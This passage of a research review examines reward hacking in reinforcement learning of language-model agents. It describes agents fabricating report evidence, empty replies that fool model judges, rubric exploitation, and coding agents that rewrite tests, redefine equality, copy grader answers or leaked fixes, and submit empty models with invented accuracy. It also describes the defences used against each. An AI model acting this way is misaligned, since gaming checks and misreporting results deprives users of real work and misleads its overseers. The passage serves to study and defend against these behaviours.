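The inserted text raised 11 of the 15 success rates, and the largest gains were 7 to 10 points. Both of version A's results on Sokoban fell by 2 to 3 points. Liu and colleagues report relative gains of 33% to 43% for version A, but applying their formula to these success rates gives 20% to 30%.

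In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the agent trained with inserted text still did worse than before training. The method therefore mostly limits what an agent forgets when it trains in a different environment. Weaker training doesn't explain the benefit, because success in the training environment changed by at most 4 points.

Like noise in an image, inserted text can disrupt some strategies, such as relying on where a line appears, but it doesn't penalise a policy that ignores the evidence. Liu and colleagues measured success in other environments but didn't measure which strategies the agents used.

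Another experiment does suggest a narrow strategy. When version A trained on ALFWorld without writing out its reasoning, it succeeded on 77.0% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 73.0% when it trained with reasoning. On WebShop, however, it succeeded on only 0.8% of tasks without reasoning, compared with 15.2% with it. The agent trained without reasoning was also tested without it, which may have lowered its WebShop score regardless of its training.

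Faulty information is a stronger test than irrelevant information because the agent has to respond to it. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) made simulated users vague or inconsistent and made tools return errors, cut-off results or false information. An agent that trusts every tool result then loses reward, while one that retries or checks can still succeed. At most half of the rollouts for each task had such faults, and the faults became more numerous and severe only when the agent did nearly as well with them as without them.

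Chen and colleagues also calculated advantages separately for faulty and clean rollouts, so that a rollout could not earn a positive advantage merely because its tools had worked. On six kinds of customer-service and shopping tasks with similar faults, the method raised average success by 3.8 points for an 8B model and 4.7 points for a 32B model, compared with the same algorithm without faults. These figures are averages of four test runs, which makes them more reliable than a single score, but they show robustness mainly to the kinds of fault used in training.

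### Why a correct answer doesn't show when to stop

An agent can also fail by not looking for evidence. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which an object is under one of four cups, and the agent has lifted two without finding it. The agent can lift another cup or guess between the remaining two. The untrained models often guessed. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and a model had just written that several answers were possible, it still answered 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and task.

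Sin and colleagues argue that an agent can't learn when to stop from a reward for the final answer, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer backed by evidence. This overstates the problem, since unlucky guesses get no reward. Suppose six of eight rollouts guess and three of those guesses are right, while the other two rollouts lift another cup and answer correctly. The guesses then have a total advantage of −1.55 and the careful rollouts +1.55, so GRPO favours lifting another cup.

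That advantage shrinks if the agent misreads what it finds or runs out of turns. Even when agents had sufficient evidence, only 66% to 92% of their answers in these experiments were correct. Models trained with a reward for the final answer were less accurate on average than the untrained models, with both GRPO and Proximal Policy Optimization.

The remedy changes the reward instead of the tasks. The simulator has the rules of each puzzle, so it can compute which answers still fit the evidence. It penalises the agent for answering while several remain, even if the guess is right. In the cups example, guessing cup 4 earns about −7 wherever the object is, and lifting another cup earns roughly zero. With this reward, the share of premature answers fell from 76–87% to 44–46%. Accuracy rose for all three models on all three sets of puzzles, mainly because the agents gathered more evidence before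 answering. The method needs a simulator that can list the possible answers, which is feasible for a puzzle but not for a business report.

Agents that search for information have the same problem. According to *DoGBench* (2026), the SeekBench study found that search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered too early in 76.5% of rollouts. Another study, CaRT, found that models may decide when to stop by counting turns instead of checking for the decisive fact.

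Agents can also make the opposite error and search for too long. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recognised useless search results but usually kept searching. The search agent Search-R1, trained with reward for the final answer, had not learned to stop either. When searches carry no penalty and the agent knows its limit, searching until the limit succeeds just as often as stopping sensibly, so success rates don't show which the agent is doing. A penalty for each search would separate the two, although too large a penalty would encourage answering early.

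### Writing the report before reading the files

Office work gives an agent more ways to finish early, because a report can look complete without being based on the files supplied with the task. *Agent-R²*, by Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes an untrained 4-billion-parameter model asked to report on materials tests. The model failed to find the measurements in a spreadsheet and made up evidence for the report. They call this shortcut behaviour, which means producing a plausible document before gathering the evidence, doing the work or checking the result.

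To train against it, they generated 4,000 tasks from descriptions of real occupations and files found on the web. The tasks averaged 2.5 attachments each, and each had a scoring guide with about 15 items. Of the numbers in these guides, 39.0% appeared only in the attachments and 19.1% had to be calculated. An agent that wrote from the instruction alone would miss many of the points, so the tasks distinguish it from an agent that uses the attachments.

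Claude Opus 4.5 provided demonstrations by solving the tasks. The small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, imitated about 3,000 of them and then trained with GRPO on the other 1,000 tasks. Another model scored each finished file against the guide, and a rollout that produced no file received 0.

Pan and colleagues measured the shortcut on GDPval, a set of 220 professional tasks, by using fixed rules to search the agents' commands and files for signs of it. For example, they used one rule to count how often an agent wrote its document immediately after an error, or one successful step later, without fixing the error.

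| Measure | Before training | After demonstrations | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval score | 32.4% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Reopened the document after writing it | 0.5% | 91.7% | 95.8% |
| Wrote the document despite an unfixed error | 55.0% | 16.0% | 11.0% |
| Fixed numerical errors | 60.7% | 79.6% | 85.7% |
| Left placeholder text in the document | 12.5% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Numbers traceable to the instruction or attachments | 31.2% | 34.6% | 38.8% |
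| Tool calls per task | 6.7 | 39.0 | 33.1 |
| Tasks completed | 86.8% | 78.2% | 90.9% |

Demonstrations account for 12.9 points of the 18.6-point gain in score and for nearly all of the change in checking. GRPO added the other 5.7 points and made the agent more likely to finish. A model that imitated all 4,000 demonstrations scored only 45.5%, so more demonstrations would not have matched the effect of GRPO. Because the untrained model already had the shortcut, the experiment shows how to remove it but does not show that this reward would have created it.

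Reopening a document doesn't prove that the agent checked it, since an agent can learn to reopen documents just by copying demonstrations. The improvement in fixing errors is better evidence of checking. Traceable numbers are harder to interpret, because a correct total may appear in neither the instruction nor the attachments.

Within each trained model, longer rollouts tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.41 between length and score after GRPO. Most of the steps GRPO removed were calculations, and the agent still read its attachments as often as before. The 40-turn limit during GRPO may also have encouraged shorter work, whereas the test allowed 100 steps.

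The effect of the task design is less clear. When Pan and colleagues replaced the real files with generated ones in 1,000 matched tasks, the score after training on demonstrations was 41.4% instead of 43.3%. The untrained model scored 32.4%, so most of that gain didn't depend on real files. Removing the scoring guides from the GRPO reward lowered the final score from 51.0% to 49.5%. Each comparison used one training run per version, and repeated scoring of the same documents doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

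A more direct test would change the numbers in the attachments but not the instruction, as Ye and colleagues did with their plotted points. The report's conclusions would then change if the agent had read the files and stay much the same if it hadn't.

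## Empty answers that a model judge marks correct

Verifiers that use fixed rules rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject many right ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that common rule-based verifiers for mathematics rejected 14% of correct responses on average, mostly because the answer took an unexpected form. Developers therefore often use a second language model as the verifier. This judge receives the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and outputs yes or no. Some judges output yes for a response that contains no answer, which gives the policy a shortcut that requires no reasoning.

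### A training run that collapsed

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem when one of their training runs failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and it drifted far from the starting model despite a KL penalty. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its replies were the same short phrase introducing a line of reasoning, with nothing after it. The judge marked about 90% of the replies correct.

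Zhao and colleagues then gave ten empty replies to a range of judges. The replies were a blank space, three punctuation marks and six opening phrases in four languages. None of them answers a question, so every yes from a judge is a false positive. The table gives the percentage of false positives in these 2025 tests, averaged over the ten replies, for three of the five question sets and for all five together.

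| Judge | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | All five sets | Highest for one reply on one set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the flaw. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct agreed closely with human graders (kappa of 0.88) because the responses they graded were real attempts at an answer.

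Within the Qwen2.5 family, judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters combined good accuracy with few false positives, but the false positive rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large model tends to solve the question itself and compare the reference answer with its own solution instead of with the response. Their explanation is supported by a test that removed the question from the judge's prompt. The 72B model's false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. It fell only to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, where a judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers match.

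Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts was less dependable. This lowered the overall rate at which the 72B model marked empty answers correct from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7B model's rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Newer judges are better at rejecting empty answers, though unevenly. In November 2026, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin) tested two of that year's models as judges on 471 mathematics problems, without showing them the question. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a typical opening phrase as a correct answer on only 3.2% of the problems, but accepted a single punctuation mark on 84.7%. Qwen3.8-27B accepted the phrase on 1.5% and accepted almost no other empty answers.

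### Teaching the judge to reject unfinished solutions

Zhao and colleagues repaired the judge by adding to its training data. They began with 160,000 published examples, each containing a question, a reference answer, a response and a verdict. They had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 of the questions and kept only the first sentence of each. This sentence typically restated the task, for example by saying that the solution would need a median and an average. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong answers and added them to the original examples, so that they made up one in nine of the total.

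They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a 32B version to predict the verdicts. None of the ten test replies appeared among the added sentences. The table compares the repaired 7B judge with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before judge training and with an existing judge built from that model using only the original examples.

| Judge training | False positives, average | False positives, highest | Agreement with people (kappa) | Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard |
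|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 80.2% |
| Original 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 82.5% |
| With 20,000 unfinished solutions | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 84.4% |

The original examples account for most of the fall from 12.6%, although the trained judges also used a different prompt. The verdicts in those examples came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge in the collapsed run, but its verdicts on real attempts were apparently good enough to train a judge that is much harder to fool.

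The added sentences made the clearest difference on NaturalReasoning, where the average false positive rate fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. The rate for a blank space fell from 11.5% to 0.1%, even though the added examples were all sentences, so the judge learned more than to reject specific openings. The 32B version was slightly weaker, with 3.6% false positives on NaturalReasoning and a kappa of 0.87.

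For the human comparison, five of the researchers graded 500 responses and settled disagreements by majority vote. The result shows that the repaired judge did not become too strict with full solutions. But the judge could have learned a new shortcut, distrusting short replies, because every added example was a single sentence with the verdict "wrong". Testing the judge on correct final answers without working would reveal this shortcut. The human comparison would miss it because its responses came from a prompt that asked for working.

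### Removing the reward instead of adding tasks

Making the judge reject empty replies leaves the policy's questions unchanged. Suppose the policy answers half of its questions correctly when it tries, and the judge accepts an empty reply 90% of the time. On every question, the expected reward for an empty reply is then 0.40 higher than for an attempt. Once the judge rejects empty replies, it is 0.50 lower. The designers don't have to choose a mixing ratio, and the policy can't keep the shortcut for the original tasks, because it no longer earns a reward there either.

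Designers have to repair the judge before the policy collapses into giving only empty replies. After that, the repaired judge would reject every rollout, the policy would have nothing to learn from, and the designers would have to restart from an earlier checkpoint.

The remedy also covers only the flaws that the judge learns to reject from its new examples. Zhao and colleagues studied the openings of answers and left closing phrases, such as those suggesting that the model has checked its result, to later work. A long wrong solution with a convincing ending is harder for a judge to reject than a lone punctuation mark.

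### Training against a repaired judge

Zhao and colleagues tested their repaired judge on ten fixed replies but did not train a policy against it. A policy in training would produce many thousands of different replies and repeat whichever earned a reward.

Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a judge on more examples made it more accurate on real attempts but easier to exploit. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge on ordinary examples of right and wrong answers, which raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. They then used it to recheck responses that a fixed rule had rejected. After about 450 training steps, the policy began to earn rewards with single symbols or long strings of nonsense, and its true accuracy fell. At its best checkpoint, the policy averaged 55.6% on six mathematics tests, compared with 57.3% for a policy trained with the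 original judge.

Huang and colleagues got more reliable rewards when they trained a policy against xVerify-3B, a judge that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. These rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marking throughout training.

Li, Wu and Liu ran the closest test of a repair like Zhao and colleagues', and Gupta and Joshi (2026) report the results in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. Li and colleagues searched for short strings that fooled a judge, fine-tuned the judge to reject them, and then trained policies against it. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge on two datasets. But a new search against the repaired judges found strings that they still accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The experiment shows that a repair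 can keep working during training, but it used only one pairing of policy and judge, so it doesn't establish that repairs usually do.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a verifier's mistakes depends less on how common they are than on whether the policy can learn to trigger them. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on a random 40% of questions, a policy reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the errors. But in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a verifier that accepted any response containing a particular word reduced accuracy on an arithmetic task from 85.6% to 0.6%. Using an accurate verifier at every second step prevented this kind of collapse, but using one at every tenth step did not.

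### Predicting which flaw training will find

Testing a judge shows which empty replies it accepts, but a policy can exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces the reply that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two in a measure they call exposure. For a training step with $N$ responses, it is

$$N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

where $p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow a given pattern and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Exposure is the number of times per step that the pattern can expect to earn a reward at the start of training.

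Suppose a training step has 256 responses. A pattern that makes up 3% of responses and that the judge marks correct 60% of the time has an exposure of about 4.6 (256 × 0.03 × 0.6). A pattern that makes up only 0.5% of responses and that the judge marks correct 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2. Lyu and colleagues predict that the policy will exploit the more common pattern first, although the judge rejects it at a higher rate.

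Lyu and colleagues tested this on 14 kinds of empty or deceptive reply, with seven judges and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the policy. The untrained policy produced only 19 such replies in 174,760 responses, so they added examples of them in a short round of fine-tuning, where each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these shares between runs so that how often the policy produced a kind of reply did not depend on how often the judge accepted it. They then measured exposure, recorded the scores and trained with GRPO for 300 steps.

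The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The table shows how often each score correctly identified the pattern that the policy exploited first.

| Score | Main runs (12) | Runs with two planted patterns (6) | Runs with one flaw patched (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 2 | 0 |

In five of the 12 main runs, the winning pattern was neither the one the judge accepted most often nor the one the policy produced most often. Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin, since doubling it halved the number of steps before that point. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs.

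The prediction failed because the measure leaves out how often the judge accepts the policy's ordinary responses. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of ordinary responses. Rollouts that followed the pattern were therefore barely better than average, so GRPO would reinforce the pattern only weakly.

This also helps explain why exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all responses on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones. An accepted exploit on a hard problem was often the only success in its group, and its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on an easy problem.

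By this measure, Zhao and colleagues' repair should work against the replies they tested. Even if 4% of the policy's responses were empty and the judge accepted them at its highest rate of 2.9%, only 0.3 empty responses per step would earn a reward. If the policy produced a newly found string as often and the judge accepted it 31% of the time, the exposure would be 3.2, above the 1.92 threshold. That threshold comes from one small policy and integer-answer mathematics, so these figures are only a rough guide.

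Exposure predicts only the first flaw that training exploits. In several runs, training later shifted to a pattern that the judge accepted more often. In two runs, patching the dominant pattern delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps before another pattern replaced it. Lyu and colleagues could measure only the patterns they already knew about, and a larger policy might produce others.

### Reward hacking with rubrics

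Open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice, often have no single reference answer. Developers instead give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets. A response can earn undeserved reward if the judge misapplies the rubric or if the rubric omits something that matters.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that three stronger models unanimously rejected.

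With the weaker judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Training with the weaker judge also harmed the policy's performance on HealthBench, a separate medical test, where the score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

The two judges made similar mistakes, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. They credited a criterion when the response met only part of it, inferred a statement that the response never made, or accepted a response that was only on the right topic, each in roughly a third of the cases. These mistakes are much subtler than accepting a punctuation mark as an answer, and truncating solutions to their first sentence would not produce examples of them.

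A stronger judge did not solve the second problem. After medical training with the stronger judge, the three evaluating models chose the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they chose the untrained model's response on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

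Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this is because about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. A policy can then score well by adding more facts, warnings and formatting. The evidence for this cause is correlational, and each condition had only one training run. A direct test would add criteria that penalise false or irrelevant claims and repeat the training.

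*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies when exploitation starts by planting known biases in a judge. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a bonus whenever its response had an irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation began by step 116 where the feature was about as common in good early responses as in bad ones, and after step 450 where it was much more common in bad ones. They suspect the other two settings showed no exploitation because the policy seldom produced the feature, which fits Lyu and colleagues' account. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

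Other remedies change the rubric or how the reward is calculated from it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that adding up criteria lets a policy make up for missing a critical one. If that criterion has a weight of 3 and four minor ones have a weight of 1 each, a response that meets only the minor ones scores 4/7, while one that meets only the critical one scores 3/7. Grouping criteria that must all hold prevents this, as long as the designers know which criteria belong together. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of criteria at each step, so the rubric varies during training. That makes it harder to tailor responses to particular criteria, but it can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair such defects before reinforcement learning begins, much as Zhao and colleagues repaired their judge.

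## Coding agents that pass tests without solving the task

A coding agent can earn full reward without working out the general solution that its designers wanted. Code seems well suited to training by reward because tests can check it without a model judge, but a passing test shows only that the code gave the expected output in one case. Agents can often read the tests, and they can sometimes edit them or download a finished solution.

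### Three shortcuts that earn the reward

An agent can fit its code to the visible tests. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model asked to write a function that returns a number's largest divisor other than itself. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, and the model wrote a function that returned 1 for every number.

An agent can also change how its code is tested instead of solving the task. It might rewrite the test function to always report success, or redefine equality so that any output matches the expected one.

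When the task is to repair a bug in an open-source project, the fix may already be public. An agent working on an old version of the project can install a newer release and copy the fix from it.

These shortcuts need different remedies. More test cases can expose code that fits only the visible tests, but they don't help if the agent can rewrite the test file. They don't expose a copied fix either, because the copied code is correct. To prevent copying, designers have to block the agent's access to the published fix.

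Tests that accept wrong code are common. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded rollouts from a dataset used to train a coding model by imitation. In 19.4% of them, the patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the real fix in a case that the bug report described. Some of these patches were presumably honest mistakes.

### Shortcut rates in finished agents

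In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often 13 models, most from 2025, took shortcuts when an honest solution was available. The tasks involved processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing files. The instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring. A hidden grader checked each result, and separate rules flagged shortcuts in the agent's commands, so a run with a correct result could still count as a shortcut.

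In one task, the agent had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, a search that takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them in two calls. In another task, R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, saw that the script never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures.

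Each task also had a harder version with more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but the same shortcuts were available. The table gives the percentage of runs that used a shortcut for five of the models.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

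The rate rose for all 13 models on the harder tasks, where the median honest solution took 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard ones. A low rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave on difficult ones.

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero started from the same pretrained model. V3's later training relied mainly on demonstrations, while R1-Zero's relied on reinforcement learning alone. The 13.3-point gap between them is far too large to be due to chance, but Thaman treats it as an association because the models' entire later training differed. The gap appeared in each of the four kinds of task, but the rates for single kinds are hard to interpret. Some are as low as 0.4%, which is less than one event in the roughly 60 scored steps that the description implies.

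Thaman then hardened the environment by removing files that could give away answers, varying file names between runs, protecting everything that affected grading, and verifying that the agent had carried out each step. Each measure alone reduced the shortcut rate from 6.5% to between 3.8% (protected grading) and 5.2% (varied names). Together they reduced it to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The combined shortcut rate was slightly lower than the roughly 1.3% expected if the measures had worked independently.

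The 6.5% figure is higher than the 13 models' average of 4.6% on standard tasks, perhaps because it includes longer chains of tasks or the harder versions. The hardening experiment also used models that had already been trained. It shows that agents take fewer shortcuts when the environment blocks those shortcuts, but an agent trained in a hardened environment might behave differently.

### Training with stronger tests

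Adding a test, like repairing a model judge, changes the verifier and not the agent's task, so there is no mixing ratio to choose.

In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o describe flawed solutions to each programming problem, then write programs to generate inputs that would make those solutions fail or run too slowly. Human-written solutions supplied the expected outputs. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO twice on the same roughly 5,000 problems, once with tests from the existing TACO dataset and once with the new tests. The table gives success rates in percent on 105 other problems.

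| Tests used in training | Single attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 38.5 | 56.2 |
| TACO | 37.0 | 57.1 |
| New tests | 39.4 | 64.8 |

The 2.5-point difference on single attempts amounts to fewer than three problems. The gain over ten attempts is larger, at eight problems, but blocking shortcuts may not account for all of it, because the new tests also rejected fewer correct programs. On programs written by a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 61% to 79%, and the share of correct programs that the tests accepted rose from 79% to 92%.

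Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, built tests from nearly correct programs. They collected faulty programs that passed some of a problem's existing tests, then asked a model for inputs that would break at least one of them but not the reference solution. They grouped the tests by which faulty programs failed them and picked tests from every group. Qwen3-32B scored 67.8% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, after training with these tests and 65.4% after training with the original ones, with about 40 tests per problem in both cases. Generating new tests and selecting varied ones each raised the score by about 1.5 points when used alone.

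About 10% of the tests that passed the automatic filter were still invalid. If these were spread at random, only 1.5% of problems would have all 40 of their tests valid, and a correct program would fail on nearly all the others. Training could hardly have worked under those conditions, so the invalid tests must be concentrated in a minority of problems or mostly harmless.

To limit the damage, Zhang and colleagues gave partial credit to programs that passed only some tests. The reward was a tenth of the fraction passed, so passing half the tests earned 0.05. Suppose eight rollouts are scored on 40 tests, one of which is invalid and fails them all. Four rollouts are correct and pass the other 39 tests, while the other four pass only 20. With an all-or-nothing reward, every advantage is zero. With partial credit, the correct rollouts earn 0.0975 and the others 0.05, which GRPO normalises to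 advantages of +1 and −1. Partial credit raised the score by 0.6 points with filtered tests and 1.2 points with unfiltered ones. The larger gain with unfiltered tests fits this explanation, although the differences are small.

Automatically written tests are often wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* found that 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair a weak test suite failed on the correct patch. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), some generated suites removed wrong solutions while rejecting almost no correct ones, but others made most correct programs time out or tested inputs that the problem had excluded. Tests that accept wrong programs can also disrupt training. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that test-set accuracy dropped suddenly midway through training when the data included unfiltered problems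 from sources with weak tests, though other flaws in those sources may have contributed.

### Repairing environments during training

The experiments with stronger tests measured accuracy but not how often the trained policy took shortcuts. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*. Their method looks for shortcuts during training and repairs the environments that allow them.

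At each GRPO step, the current tests determine the reward for each of the policy's rollouts. Detectors then check the passing rollouts for signs of a shortcut, such as edits to protected files, reads of stored test data or a redefinition of equality. They also rerun the code in a clean copy of the environment. A flagged rollout keeps its reward, but a second model, Qwen3-32B, uses the evidence to propose a repair to the environment.

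The repair takes effect only if it leaves the task description and existing tests intact, makes the shortcut fail, and lets known good solutions still pass. The last two checks protect against false alarms, in which the flagged code is a valid solution, because a repair that made such code fail would normally make the known solutions fail too. In two main runs, the detectors raised 448 false alarms, and the checks rejected every resulting repair. The full version of the method also applies a successful repair to other environments with the same structure.

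Lu and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate 8,000 honest solutions and 3,000 shortcuts, then trained it for 160 steps on 256 code repositories with eight kinds of weakness. A rollout counted as a hack if it passed the tests used for reward but failed a hidden correctness check. The table compares the method with several alternatives, and all figures are percentages. The last three columns come from eight attempts at each of 120 new tasks with unrepaired weaknesses.

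| Training | Hacks during training | Hacks on new tasks | Correct, single attempt | Correct at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0 | 9.1 | 24.2 |
| No defence | 36.9 | 83.0 | 9.5 | 21.7 |
| Remove flagged tasks | 44.6 | 89.4 | 9.6 | 21.7 |
| No reward for flagged rollouts | 0.1 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 38.3 |
| Ignore flagged rollouts | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.0 | 40.0 |
| Repair before training only | 37.2 | 84.7 | 10.3 | 20.8 |
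| Repair before training, copied to similar tasks | 0.05 | 0.3 | 19.3 | 41.7 |
| Repair during training, copied to similar tasks | 0.06 | 0.0 | 19.7 | 46.7 |

Removing flagged tasks did worst, because one false alarm among 16 rollouts was enough to discard a task. By step 55, only 5 of the 256 tasks were left. Withholding reward from flagged rollouts prevented nearly all hacks but also penalized slow but legitimate solutions. The detectors flagged more than ten times as many of these solutions as real shortcuts.

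Lu and colleagues conclude that repairing during training and copying repairs each improve accuracy. The evidence for copying is strong when repairs are made before training, where the repair model fixed 9 of the 256 environments without copying and 192 with it. The benefit of repairing during training is less certain when copying is already used. It adds 5 points (six tasks) over eight attempts but only 0.4 points on single attempts, and each condition had only one training run.

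The policy trained with repairs had no successful hacks in 960 attempts on the unrepaired tasks, so the repairs did more than block particular exploits. But the starting model had none on these tasks either, despite having been shown demonstrations of shortcuts. The repairs therefore prevented hacking from developing, which is easier than removing it.

Another run began from a policy that already took shortcuts. Repairing the tasks cut its hack rate during training from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but after 80 steps it still hacked in 85.7% of attempts on the unrepaired tasks. The rate counts only successful hacks, so it may have fallen during training largely because the old exploits had stopped working. The policy may also have learned to behave differently on tasks that still had a weakness. Recording failed shortcut attempts would help distinguish these explanations.

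Lu and colleagues also studied 32 repositories with secure files but only two or three visible tests per task. One task asked for the largest value of a formula, and the correct answer was 1 for both test inputs, 3 and 7. The policy learned to return 1 for every input that is one less than a power of two, which is wrong for 15. The usual detectors miss such code because it doesn't access or change anything forbidden.

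To find programs that passed the visible tests without solving the task, the system generated new inputs and compared the passing programs' outputs. If the outputs differed, the repair model wrote new tests, and the reference solution supplied the expected answers.

| Training on tasks with few tests | Environment repairs | Hacks during training | Correct, single attempt | Correct at least once in eight |
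|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure files only | 0 | 22.3% | 13.0% | 31.7% |
| Usual detectors and repair | 1 | 22.2% | 13.7% | 35.0% |
| With comparison of outputs | 88 | 2.1% | 13.9% | 35.0% |

Stronger tests cut hacking by a factor of ten but hardly changed accuracy on other tasks. The run with the usual detectors reached the same 35.0% accuracy while hacking as often as the first run. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of whether added tests have removed a shortcut. The experiment was small and lasted only 60 steps, so stronger tests might improve accuracy in longer training.

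### Removing published solutions: MiMo-V2.6

When Xiaomi trained its MiMo-V2.6 models on repairs to real software projects, the main problem was that agents copied existing fixes. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes one rollout in which an agent that had to repair an old version of the testing tool pytest installed a newer version and read the corrected source code. In other rollouts, the agent downloaded the current code from the project's website or looked up the discussion of the original bug.

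Xiaomi's first remedy was to add training examples built from earlier shortcuts during mid-training, the stage between general pretraining and reinforcement learning. In each example, the model identifies the faulty reasoning, revises that turn and continues with a genuine fix. These examples teach the intended behaviour directly, so the policy doesn't have to find it by chance.

Xiaomi then cleaned the environments. It deleted build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and caches that could contain the solution, along with every later commit in the project's history. It also restricted network access and told the agent not to look for existing solutions. A second agent then searched the cleaned environments for remaining leaks, starting from known examples, and found many exploits that Xiaomi hadn't seen in training. Xiaomi repeated the cleaning and searching until the second agent could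 find no successful exploit in any environment.

Audits continued during reinforcement learning. For many coding tasks, a grading agent compared the rollouts in each group and set the reward to zero when it confirmed that one had used a leaked solution. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout the final training of both models. Each step had about 25,000 rollouts, so 2% would be about 500 per step.

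The 2% figure reflects all these measures together, and Xiaomi reports no comparison run without them. It says the mid-training examples improved the model's alignment but doesn't quantify the effect. To assess the cleaning, it tracked the share of environments in which the searching agent found an exploit, which measures the environments rather than the policy.

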